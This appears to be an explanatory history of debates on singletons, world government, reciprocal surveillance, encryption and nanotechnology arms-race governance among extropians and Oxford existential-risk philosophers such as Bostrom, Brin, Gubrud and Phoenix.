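# Singletons, global coordination and surveillance in Oxford existential-risk philosophy

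## Where the question of world order came from

Since the late 1990s a small group of philosophers, many of whom later worked at the University of Oxford, has asked whether humanity can survive its own technology while many independent governments share power. Some have taken seriously the possibility that it cannot, and that survival may require a single supreme authority and far closer monitoring of individuals than any free society now accepts. The central figure is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His term for a world under one top-level authority, "singleton", is the usual one in this literature. Bostrom has analysed many more arrangements than he has recommended, and readers have sometimes confused the two.

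Bostrom was discussing the question of world order in 1998, before the institute was founded, on an internet mailing list where most people wanted government to shrink or vanish.

### The extropians

The list belonged to one wing of transhumanism, the view that people may use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and eventually death. Transhumanists reject the assumption that the human condition stays fixed while tools, wealth and customs change. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) attributed this assumption to practically all political thinking.

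Max More, a British philosopher who had studied at Oxford before moving to California, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thought that its mailing list, started in 1991, was probably more important. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list. Bostrom recalled that the messages varied greatly in quality, but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. Among the more thoughtful regulars he named Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and the economist Robin Hanson.

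More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out extropian politics under the heading of "spontaneous order", meaning order that grows out of voluntary dealings without a planner. He argued that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, and that market prices carry more information than any organisation could gather. He also argued that central command narrows exploration and silences dissent, and that compulsion stops people from taking responsibility because what happens to them no longer depends on what they choose. More concluded that society was evolving away from both authoritarianism and democracy, towards a "polycentric" system in which autonomous agents share power. He had a more personal reason as well, which was that extropians wanted to experiment on their own bodies and minds, and the state was the institution most likely to stop them.

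More conceded that planned orders have their place. But he accused "apocalyptic" environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe, and he trusted markets and new technology to remove the limits they worried about.

*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) cites a poll of the extropian list from early that year in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist. James Hughes also reports that when someone raised the catastrophic potential of a new technology, the others usually dismissed it as easy to fix or worth the risk. Hughes, a sociologist, was an officer of a rival organisation and wanted transhumanism to move left, so his account is not neutral. The poll is also weak evidence about 1996, because it was taken in 2002 and covered only those who chose to answer. Hanson, one of the list's doubters, admitted in a July 1996 message that he had trouble seeing why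 spontaneous order was so central. More himself later replaced the principle with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control but made room for the rule of law.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 (Hughes dates it to 1997). They wanted an organization for transhumanists "across the political spectrum" and, as Bostrom recalled, an academically respectable movement that did not seem like a cult.

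Unlike More's principles, the founding documents treat the dangers of technology and the political order of the world as one subject, though they do not call for world government. The first version of the Transhumanist Declaration, which Hughes reprints, warns against needless prohibitions, but it also warns that intelligent life might go extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. It calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". The accompanying list of questions and answers, which Bostrom wrote with help from Sandberg, More and others, presents peace and international cooperation as ways to reduce the chance that anyone uses dangerous technologies irresponsibly. It also expresses the hope that the rule of law will extend to relations between countries.

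The older transhumanist F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, argued in the 1970s for world government and world citizenship. According to Hughes, the extropians mostly ignored that part of his work.

### From the mailing list to Oxford

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, written while he was at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new role for philosophers with a broad scientific education. They could take on some of the most important problems about the future, including threats to the survival of intelligent life. He wrote that these problems fall between the sciences and that specialists leave them to politicians and the popular press.

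The Future of Humanity Institute provided offices and funding for work on that proposal. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, credits its start to James Martin, whose donation to Oxford paid for the first three years. At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for it. Around 2010 the focus moved to catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The foundation Open Philanthropy granted the institute £13.3 million in 2018, and just before the pandemic it had about forty staff.

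The institute closed on 16 April 2024 because of decisions by the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence and says his history is not unbiased, blames a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution in a statement that appears in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*.

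Besides Bostrom and Sandberg, five people recur in the debates about world order:

- Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers.
- William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, wrote on moral uncertainty with Ord and became a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.
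- Stuart Armstrong worked on AI safety at the institute from the early 2010s and, with Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled a race to build AI.
- Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to set up its programme on the governance of AI.
- Robin Hanson, the economist from the extropian list, was a research associate of the institute and later argued against a single world authority.

### Existential risk

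An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reached the concept by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are global and terminal, whereas car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

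Because the second half of the definition covers lost potential, a Nazi-style empire that lasted for ever would be an existential disaster on Bostrom's account. One that lasted ten years would be horrible, but humanity could recover. From the start, his list of existential risks therefore included two kinds of bad world government among other catastrophes: a "misguided" one that halts progress and uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and a repressive one that realises only a sliver of what the future could hold.

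Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He offered this as a subjective opinion, and it is hard to give it more weight than that. He added that the stakes would justify serious attention even if the probability were about 1%, and most of what he says about policy requires only this weaker claim.

Existential risks raise the question of world order for three reasons. People normally learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, which every country enjoys whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. And if most countries ban a dangerous technology but a few less scrupulous ones develop it, the ban may protect nobody. In 2002 Bostrom recommended a gradual shift from national strength towards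 an "integrated international security system", but he left open which policies would achieve it. He also saw a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology because it would help to enforce regulation, though the same technology could make the misguided world government he described impossible to overthrow.

### Why rivals arm when neither wants to

The hold-out country is an example of a coordination problem, in which parties acting on their own incentives help bring about a result they would all rather avoid. (Game theorists often reserve the term for a narrower class of games and call the case below a prisoner's dilemma.) The standard example is an arms race. Suppose two governments, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The numbers show how much each government values the outcome, with A's value first.

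| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming. Arming is better for A by one point whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. This can happen even if neither is wicked or stupid, and a promise to restrain does not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

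An authority above both governments could deter arming by fining any government it catches. Cheating gains one point, so the expected fine must exceed one point. If the fine is two points, inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. If they catch four in ten, the expected fine is 0.8 points and a government still gains by arming. An authority that sees little of what governments do can therefore deter arming only with very large fines, which is why proposals for stronger authority and more surveillance often appear together.

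Even with the scores in the table, a treaty can survive without a supreme authority if the two governments face the same choice year after year and can observe each other. Each can then threaten to arm for good once the other does. A government that cheats gains one point now but loses one in every later round, so cheating is a net loss for any government that values next year more than half as much as this year. But the threat works only if there are later rounds, and a weapon that could destroy civilization might prevent them.

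The payoffs may also be wrong. If the reward for arming alone is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and the other side harmless, each government prefers not to arm as long as it expects the other not to. They then need reassurance, which inspections might supply without any power to punish. Much of the later disagreement about world order is over which of these games describes the world.

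Three terms for the possible remedies are easy to confuse. A world government is a state-like institution that rules the whole world. Global governance is any reliable means of solving the most serious coordination problems between states, with or without a world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and a world government is only one of the forms it could take.

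### A supreme authority among libertarians

A movement that feared the state produced some of the most discussed arguments for a supreme authority. This may be partly because both sides expected technology to give individuals enormous powers. More concluded that individuals would soon have no need of a state, while Bostrom worried that no one would be safe from their neighbours, and he raised that worry with More's own subscribers.

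In a message to the extropian list on 8 September 1998, Bostrom described a singleton as a power with no external competitors, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. Although this sounds like what the extropians opposed, he wrote on 22 November that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that its goal might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. Another subscriber, Peter McCluskey, replied that the right name for such a singleton was "noncoercive world government", and that if the words sounded odd together, this probably reflected the difficulty of satisfying all of Bostrom's desires.

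On 29 November Bostrom answered that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. He wrote that if people lived as uploads, minds running on computers, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from forming their own communities. Libertarians want much the same protections from the law, but under Bostrom's arrangement these protections would all depend on one power with no rival.

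## The transparent society and surveillance that runs both ways

Two years before Bostrom described his singleton to the extropians, they argued about how ordinary people could watch those who watch them. David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer, set off the argument with an essay in the December 1996 issue of *Wired*. He expanded it into a book, *The Transparent Society* (1998), and much of the essay reappears in the first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*. Brin argues there that cheap cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says, but that people can still choose who sees the pictures. He wanted everyone to see them. This is reciprocal surveillance, in which citizens watch the powerful while the powerful watch them.

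### Two cities

Brin asks the reader to imagine two cities ten or twenty years ahead. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, only the police can watch the footage, and they can look for dissent as easily as for muggings. In the second, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out late checks the next corner before she turns it. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows strangers are watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places but not from police headquarters, where citizens can watch the bookings and even the camera control room.

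Brin offers no third city without cameras, because he thought their spread had already begun. By his account, sixty cameras in the English town of King's Lynn had cut crime in the areas they covered to a seventieth of its former level, and Britain had more than 300,000 cameras by 1998. He gives no figures for similar towns without cameras, so it is hard to tell how much the cameras in King's Lynn achieved. But his forecast that cameras would spread requires only that police forces and voters believed they worked.

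He also thought that privacy laws would fail, because cameras would shrink until nobody could find them, and the rich, the police and a technical elite would always have better equipment. A ban would then restrict only the people who already had the least power.

### How mutual accountability works

Brin's case for the second city rests on a view of how free societies correct their mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

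1. People with power make errors and abuse their position. They also hate criticism, so they try to stop others from seeing what they do.
2. If anyone can look into the police station, a stranger may notice an abuse that the victim could never have proved alone.
3. The stranger can take it to reporters, lawyers or voters, who can make the official pay for it.
4. Officials know this and behave better in advance.
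5. Other people can see the watchers too, which makes idle snooping embarrassing.

Brin illustrates the last step with a restaurant. Diners mostly leave one another alone, partly from good manners and partly because a person who stares risks getting caught. If the law made restaurants put up paper screens, a voyeur could poke a small hole and stare without getting caught. He concludes that people may need accountability to have privacy.

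The comparison works less well for cameras because, unlike a diner, someone filmed by a lamp-post camera cannot see who is watching unless the system reveals it. Brin mentions software that might alert people to their watchers, but only as one of many questions the second city would have to settle. In February 1998, a subscriber to the extropian list said that full transparency required knowing "who's looking at what". This reminded Sandberg of Trevor Goodchild, a dictator in the animated series *Æon Flux* who decrees that everybody shall watch everybody but keeps some dirty secrets for himself.

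Brin does not want to abolish privacy. Homes in his second city are off limits, and he says he would find either city hard to get used to. But he thinks that liberty depends on accountability and that privacy is a product of liberty, so if he had to give up either privacy or accountability, he would give up privacy.

### The case for strong cryptography

The fiercest opposition came from the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who expected encryption to protect individuals from the state. Some of them also wrote to the extropian list, including the programmer Hal Finney, who said that Brin thought privacy was evil. Brin replied that he believed the opposite. He wrote that armour would be useless against the powerful and that he would rather have a light saber.

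Finney had some grounds for his reading, because about two years earlier he had seen a draft of the book that discussed the Clipper chip, a US government plan to keep access to encrypted communications. By Finney's account, Brin proposed in it a "Third Option" under which the government would have no monopoly on eavesdropping, but nobody could send messages that the average person could not read. Brin did not deny writing this. He said he had offered it as a contrarian, because no cypherpunk would admit that mutual transparency was an option. He also accepted that people would soon encrypt a great deal, during a brief "age of fog". In the published chapter, Brin asks only for more attention to openness and concedes that privacy advocates are probably right in some cases.

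Finney also made a positive case for privacy. He wrote that freedom is control over one's actions, and that privacy extends this control to information about oneself. People have often gained both by getting away from those who watched them, for example by leaving a small town for the anonymity of a city. He thought the American colonists had learned independence in a similar way, far from British control. Brin answered that freedom depends on how well people can hold their leaders to account, and hardly at all on personal secrecy. His example was Scandinavia, where people are very free and can look up a good deal about their neighbours.

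Each of them had at most a few hand-picked examples, and Brin's claim that history supported him every time was too strong. In *brin on privacy*, another subscriber, John K. Clark (1996), pointed to the people who sold false papers to Jews under the Nazis. He also asked whether someone who thought freedom would die without accountability must oppose the secret ballot. This was a good question, because the secret ballot lets voters punish the powerful without fear.

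Robin Hanson agreed that a huge loss of privacy was coming, but in *Brin on Privacy* (1996) he identified a gap in Brin's argument. Brin assumed that the powerful would watch everyone else, but treated it as an open question whether everyone else could watch them. Brin's conclusion follows from these assumptions. Hanson wrote that if people could never watch the powerful but could still stop the powerful from watching them, the obvious choice would be privacy. Brin replied that in that case encryption would not matter "an iota", because armed men can always break down the door. Hanson suspected that Brin was exaggerating, because authoritarian regimes differ greatly in how badly they treat people, and the resources needed to crush each person should affect how often they do it.

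Much of the dispute over encryption is also about expense. Clark argued that a user who doubles the work of encrypting a message makes the code millions of times harder to break. Brin answered that a wasp-sized camera on the ceiling could read the keystrokes before the computer encrypts them. But another subscriber, Mark, wrote in September 1998 that sending tiny cameras after one person is much harder than scanning everybody's unencrypted email on a central server. Both sides can be right, because encryption may not save someone whom the state has singled out, yet it can stop the state from cheaply reading everyone's mail. How long that protection lasts depends on the price of the cameras, which Brin expected to keep falling.

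### Would the powerful share the view?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubted that Brin's second city was achievable. In November 1997 he wrote that only the government can spy on people in a surveillance society, while everyone can spy on everyone in a transparent society. He asked what would stop the rich from buying privacy, or stop whoever ran the cameras from keeping the pictures. Dai also worried that arguing for transparency would make a surveillance society more likely. On this view, Brin's readers might accept the cameras without ever getting access to them.

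Damien Sullivan, who had read Brin's manuscript, replied that the United States already had a Freedom of Information Act, that shops sold cheap cameras to anyone, and that voters could demand the public footage. Brin relied on similar pressures. He wrote that the powerful employ "flunkies", who can leak. He admitted that this gave him a reason to protect anonymous whistleblowers, although he disliked anonymity.

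Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who had been building and wearing his own cameras since the 1980s, took an approach that needed less cooperation from institutions. He coined the word "sousveillance", from the French for "below", for recording by the people an institution normally records. In 2003 he, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described taking wearable cameras into places that filmed their visitors, where guards and staff often reacted to them. Citizens with their own cameras don't depend on the police to release footage, but they can record only what happens in front of them, whereas Brin's proposal would let them look inside the control room.

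### A citizen and a police force

People who can all watch each other may not have equal power to act on what they see. Peter Trei (1999), writing to the cypherpunks' list, observed that a government with a monopoly of force can rule as a dictatorship even if the people see everything it sees, provided it does not mind looking like one. An exchange on the extropian list in March 2000 made the point more bluntly: anyone who tries to organise or find a weapon gets shot, because the government sees that too. Someone replied that the same openness would make it hard for a despot to seize power. Dan, another subscriber, answered that a despot might win a popular mandate first.

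Suppose an officer hits a man during an arrest. The police have recordings of the man, but he also has a recording of the incident, so the police can no longer lose the only evidence. His recording also protects the officer if the man lies about what happened.

Whether footage deters an officer depends on what other people do with it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cameras raise the chance of such an assault coming to light from 10% to 90%. If the courts punish half of the assaults that come to light, the officer's risk of punishment rises from 5% to 45%, which would probably change how he behaves. If they punish one in fifty, it rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, and he can more or less ignore the camera. Footage therefore deters abuse more in societies that already hold officials accountable. Brin drew most of his evidence from countries with working courts and a free press, whereas Trei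 was describing a country without them.

The police depend less on others to act on their recordings. If the man complains, they can search months of street footage for some minor offence and arrest him for it, while he cannot arrest anybody. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this imbalance as an objection to Brin a decade after the book came out. *Privacy and Power* (Schneier 2008) argues that when an officer demands identification, the citizen's name gives the officer access to police databases, while the officer's name gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier therefore favoured openness for government and opposed surveillance of everyone without a warrant or probable cause. He accepted the part of Brin's proposal that checks the police but rejected the part that exposes the man they arrested. Brin would say that this exposure is coming anyway, which again raises Hanson's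 question about what people can still choose.

When everyone can watch everyone, the public may also punish harmless eccentrics as readily as violent policemen. In *"Transparent" Monoculture*, Reilly Jones (1998) wrote that mutual watching suits monasteries and Puritan villages because their members share a morality, but he expected serious trouble where ideals conflict. Finney saw the attraction of laws that bind everyone, including those who pass them, but he feared a dictatorship of the majority because laws that people routinely ignore would suddenly become enforceable.

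### A single destructive act

In July 1998 Sandberg raised what he called "the problem of destruction". As weapons improve, fewer people can do more harm, and in the extreme case one person could destroy the world from home. He expressed the expected damage as the size of the population multiplied by the share of people who would use such weapons and by the level of technology. In a population of six billion, even one in a billion would be six people. He thought this was not yet a major problem, and he did not assume that defences would fail.

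Sandberg considered Brin's proposal one possible answer because it keeps track of people without giving the government all the power. But he noted that even a fairly dense system of observation might miss a basement laboratory.

Brin had designed his remedy for a different problem. His book opens with a chapter on crime, official blunders and above all the abuse of power, and leaves the security of global civilization to the last two chapters. An abusive police force acts again and again, so the public can catch it, punish it and learn from the episode. Its officers mostly fear exposure, but a person willing to die with everyone else does not, and no public would remain to hold him accountable. On the extropian list, Brin came closest to this case with Ted Kaczynski, who posted bombs to his victims anonymously. But Kaczynski killed three people over many years, and the police eventually caught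 him. When Brin (2015) later considered cameras and lie detectors good enough for "ubiquitous law enforcement", an idea he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, the danger he discussed was still Big Brother.

In *The World in 2050*, a dialogue set fifty years ahead, Bostrom (2000) imagines a global surveillance network that stops terrorists from building self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere. One character insists that the system must be "transparent in both directions" so that it does not turn into suppression. Another warns that a single security breach would be enough to end civilization.

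Finney was uncomfortable to see the characters endorse transparency. Bostrom replied that he had postulated the network because it made a convenient and reasonably realistic scenario, and he challenged Finney to name a technological solution without serious complications of its own. The dialogue is therefore poor evidence of what Bostrom recommended. Better evidence comes from an interview the following year, Nanotech-Now's *nick bostrom interview* (2001), in which he listed working for transparency and developing surveillance technology faster among sensible responses to the danger.

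The two purposes can also conflict. If every citizen can look into every laboratory and into the surveillance control room, a would-be attacker can copy what he sees in the laboratories and find out which basements the cameras miss. Bostrom's later "freedom tag" is a recording device that everyone would wear, and proposals for "structured transparency" limit who learns what. Both give up some of the equal access that Brin considered essential.

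## Nanotechnology arms races and plans for a global administration, 1986 to 2004

The idea of self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, which Bostrom used in his dialogue, came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed computer-controlled devices called assemblers, which would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place. He called the field nanotechnology because the working parts would measure nanometres (billionths of a metre). Other researchers later used the word for much more ordinary work, so Drexler's version is now usually called "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing".

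Proponents of nanotechnology expected it to upset the balance of power very quickly, mostly because the machines could copy themselves. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) cites Drexler's later estimate that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. At that rate, one factory would become about sixteen million within a day, if material and energy held out. Countries normally need years to build the plants and train the workers to expand their arms industries. With self-copying factories, a government whose research was a few months ahead might soon be far better armed than its rivals.

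### Drexler's leading force

Drexler thought that a speck of replicating machinery made from ordinary elements could be more dangerous than a nuclear arsenal. It would also be harder to control, because nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants that inspectors can find. Besides accidents, he worried that tiny machines and artificial intelligence could help a state infiltrate a territory and then rule it, whereas bombs can only destroy. A state that no longer needed people as workers or soldiers would also have less reason to look after them.

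Drexler did not think anyone could stop the research. If one country gave it up, others would carry on, and inspectors would struggle to verify a worldwide ban on work that fits into an ordinary laboratory. He therefore concentrated on the "leading force", whoever reached the technology first. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead and develop assemblers together, because their institutions already restrain them to some extent. He also looked for ways to cooperate with rivals such as the Soviet Union.

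The lead would give researchers time to develop defences. They could begin in sealed assembler laboratories, tiny workspaces that let information out but no machines. They could then design "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would find and attack dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Someone would have to finish the shields before others learned to build the replicators.

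But a worldwide shield would have to operate on the territory of countries that did not build it. Those countries would need to trust that the shield could be used only for defense, and Drexler hoped that careful design and international involvement would reassure them. If any refused, the leading force would have to leave a gap in the shield or impose it on them. Imposing it would bring the world close to what Bostrom later called a singleton.

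### Gubrud on evenly matched rivals

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland doubted that any country would get so far ahead. He observed that many industrial countries were already doing the early research. He expected each extra year of lead to cost much more than the last, so even countries that could not afford a crash programme might finish soon after the winner. Nuclear weapons would protect the countries that were behind, and he doubted that a democracy would attack a large country without provocation. He therefore expected several powers to acquire the technology at about the same time and thought they would be unable to keep a stable armed peace.

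His argument used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if building faster than a rival brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking or mobilising first brings one.

A nanotechnology arms race would be unstable because the machines could copy themselves. If they doubled every fifteen minutes, as Gubrud thought advanced replicators might, a country that started an hour late would be four generations behind and face sixteen times as many machines as it had. If they doubled once a day, an hour's delay would make little difference. The danger depends on how long a rival takes to notice compared with how fast the machines multiply, and Gubrud expected early replicators to multiply more slowly. Both sides would eventually run short of matter and energy, so a latecomer might catch up, which would give the leader a reason to attack before it lost its advantage.

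Crises would be unstable because the two sides' forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit. Nuclear deterrence had relied partly on submarines that nobody could find, but swarms of tiny sensors would find them. An attacker could also strike everywhere at once, before warnings, which travel no faster than light, could pass between the victim's machines. The attacker's advantage would grow as the machines got closer together.

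Gubrud was less certain about nuclear weapons. Deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs might make a limited arsenal useless, but a frightened government could use the new factories to build millions of warheads. He thought such arsenals ought to deter anyone from starting a war, but he was unsure that commanders would stay calm. He also expected local manufacturing to replace much international trade, which would remove a shared interest in peace.

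In the repeated arms race, each government restrains itself because the other can retaliate next year. Gubrud thought a rival might have only hours to respond, and the loser might never get another chance. He wanted governments to ban weapons in orbit and to settle who owns the resources of space and the sea before those resources became worth fighting over. Governments could also let treaty partners monitor their territory for mass production of arms, or preparations for it. But he expected weak controls to collapse in a serious crisis. He wrote that the world would eventually need "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime".

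Gubrud did not want a world government that might become a tyranny, and he expected nations to keep their local laws and customs. He did not explain how a regime strong enough to stop a nanotechnology arms race would be too weak to oppress people.

### Self-regulation and relinquishment

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Chris Peterson founded in California in 1986, preferred to begin with the developers. Its guidelines grew out of a 1999 workshop and dealt mostly with accidents. Under the guidelines, developers should not make replicators that can copy themselves in the wild. They could make their machines depend on an artificial fuel, and encrypt the blueprints so that a copying error would scramble them instead of producing a working mutant. The guidelines favoured self-regulation by industry wherever possible. They suggested that insurers might give discounts to companies that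 complied, and that only people who accepted the rules should get the tools for developing the technology.

Rules like these might well influence a company that fears lawsuits, but they are less likely to influence a defence ministry, which does not need insurance. The guidelines acknowledged that countries would have to find ways to restrict deliberate misuse, but did not specify how. In a later version, the Foresight Institute distinguished nanomaterials from "productive nanosystems", which might take more than a decade to mature and would raise different regulatory problems.

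Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his April 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because these groups would need knowledge more than rare materials. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium.

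Relinquishment would still have required inspections. Joy wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, and he recognised that it would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also asked scientists to adopt a strong code of conduct and to blow the whistle when necessary.

Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, gave two reasons why relinquishing nanotechnology would fail. China, Europe and Japan all had thriving programmes, so somebody would develop the technology anyway. And its benefits, from medical breakthroughs to clean and cheap manufacturing, were too good for people to give up.

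### One administration for every nanofactory

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small New York think tank, in 2002. They wanted almost everyone to have access to a nanofactory, but without letting anyone decide alone what it could make. The machine would be about the size of a microwave oven, with the molecular machinery fixed inside so it could not escape and multiply. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," Treder said in a release that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory design study prompts concern*.

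Phoenix and Treder therefore proposed to restrict the factory itself:

- **Permission.** The factory would ask a central controller before it made anything, and would build only designs that carried the cryptographic signature of a central library.
- **Building blocks.** Designers could freely combine blocks about a thousand atoms across, several times smaller than a bacterium. A block could contain a motor or a computer, but no machinery for assembling molecules, so nobody could use the blocks to build a new kind of nanofactory.
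- **Approval.** Software could approve simple products, while people would assess more dangerous ones much as safety regulators do now. Governments could bar a design from their territory, and its owner could charge for it.
- **Tampering.** The factory could report any attempt to open it and permanently disable itself if someone cut the connection. The controller could also shut down a whole model remotely after discovering a flaw.

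Phoenix and Treder wanted the first nanofactory to be widely available, partly for security, so that fewer people would have a reason to develop their own. If people could not get legal factories, they would buy or build illegal ones, and a single unrestricted factory could make as many copies of itself as its owner wanted.

They thought that engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", and the controls would have needed to be. If, to use invented numbers, a hundred million homes each had a factory with a one in a hundred million chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, the chance of at least one successful attack that year would still be about 63%. The controller could not switch off the illegal copies.

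The think tank also wanted the control to be international. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2003) argued that no economic or political power could risk letting a competitor control the technology. That October, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) called for a collaborative international structure. Treder admitted that nobody needed it yet, but thought it might take twenty years to create and that the technology could arrive sooner. In a 2005 talk printed in the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology (2006), he said that the safest course in an ideal world would be a single development programme that all countries joined. He warned that any nation, company or individual with a monopoly could soon rule the world.

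Phoenix and Robert Chappell had sketched a governing body in *Administering Nanotechnology*, an undated Foresight Institute post. They borrowed the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between the ethics of "guardians", such as soldiers and police, and the ethics of commerce. Phoenix added "librarians", such as programmers who give their work away. Each group would have a branch, which would work out its own policy and then bargain with the others. The guardian branch would include all the major industrial nations, and the commercial branch might resemble a large consortium.

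The organisation would inspect military programmes, watch for independent assembler projects, certify products and developers, and handle education and "propaganda". It would even decide whether people could download programs for making psychoactive drugs or contraceptives. It or a parallel body would need actual control over the technology's deployment.

Phoenix relied on the balance between the branches to prevent abuse, and compared it with the checks and balances of the American government. The branches could hold internal votes, but the public would not elect the organisation as a whole. In his December 2002 paper, Phoenix preferred several organisations because he thought a single organisation could hardly follow such different ethics. He accepted that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force against "random people or property", and wrote that it was crucial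 that the force be incorruptible. He hoped that rules against trading and in favour of exclusiveness would help keep it honest.

This is the weakest part of the plan, because whoever controlled the library's signature could order factories to make weapons and then disable everyone else's. Phoenix had assigned force to the guardians and described the merchants and librarians as avoiding it, so it is hard to see what those two groups could do if the guardians seized the controller. The founders did see the general danger. Treder warned of abusive restrictions and constant intrusive surveillance in the IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, and he and Phoenix listed oppressive worldwide governance among the technology's risks in *Small Machines, Big Choices*.

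### Bostrom on bad world governments and preemptive force

Bostrom, then at Yale, had compared some of these dangers in his 2002 paper on existential risk. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his rough ranking of ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. He expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than defences against them, which would leave a period of vulnerability. He also cited Gubrud's argument about arms races, and the "integrated international security system" he recommended has the same name as Gubrud's.

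Bostrom worried more about the repressive world government on his list than the misguided one. He thought a small group could create a repressive government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Under a misguided government, humanity would survive but never develop further, and he thought outcomes of this kind were much less likely than sudden extinction.

On global coordination, Bostrom wrote that countries should ideally share the costs of reducing existential risk fairly, but that an unfair system would be better than none. He did not think that bribes would necessarily bring every irresponsible country into a treaty, because each could hold out for more. He therefore recommended keeping a "last-resort readiness" for preemptive action, and explained it with an example:

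1. A leading laboratory has built an assembler, and other laboratories will soon have one.
2. Dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences, and designs for them may already be on the internet.
3. Without controls, a hate group or a lone psychopath will eventually release one and destroy the biosphere.
4. Most countries agree to limit the use of assemblers temporarily and to accept thorough monitoring, but a few refuse.
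5. The others first try persuasion and pressure. If these fail, they must use force or the threat of force.

Bostrom wanted the intervention to be no greater than necessary, and suggested that the attackers might compensate the country's people. But he wrote that a country's "mere decision" to go ahead without sufficient regulation would count as aggression. He thought democracies should accept this reasoning in advance, because if they waited for the danger to be demonstrated, nobody might survive to act on it.

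The conclusion is hard to resist if one accepts all the facts in the example, but real governments would have to act on intelligence reports and forecasts. In 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that investigators never found. The threat of preemption might also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, because a country that expects an attack has a reason to hide its laboratories and work faster. Bostrom had described how incentives to strike first can destabilise a crisis, but he did not ask whether his own proposal would add to them.

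Bostrom also recommended a gentler policy, "differential technological development", or speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He thought a watertight ban would be extremely difficult in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. He argued for more surveillance, and added in a footnote that it seemed important to aim for Brin's two-way transparency.

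### Free-market replies

Glenn Reynolds, an American law professor, wrote *Forward to the Future* (2002) for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. He preferred civilian nanotechnology research under modest regulation to a ban or confinement to the military. His model was genetic engineering, where scientists had drawn up their own safety rules in the 1970s. According to Phoenix and Treder, he accepted that some restriction was probably necessary but warned that too much would encourage covert development.

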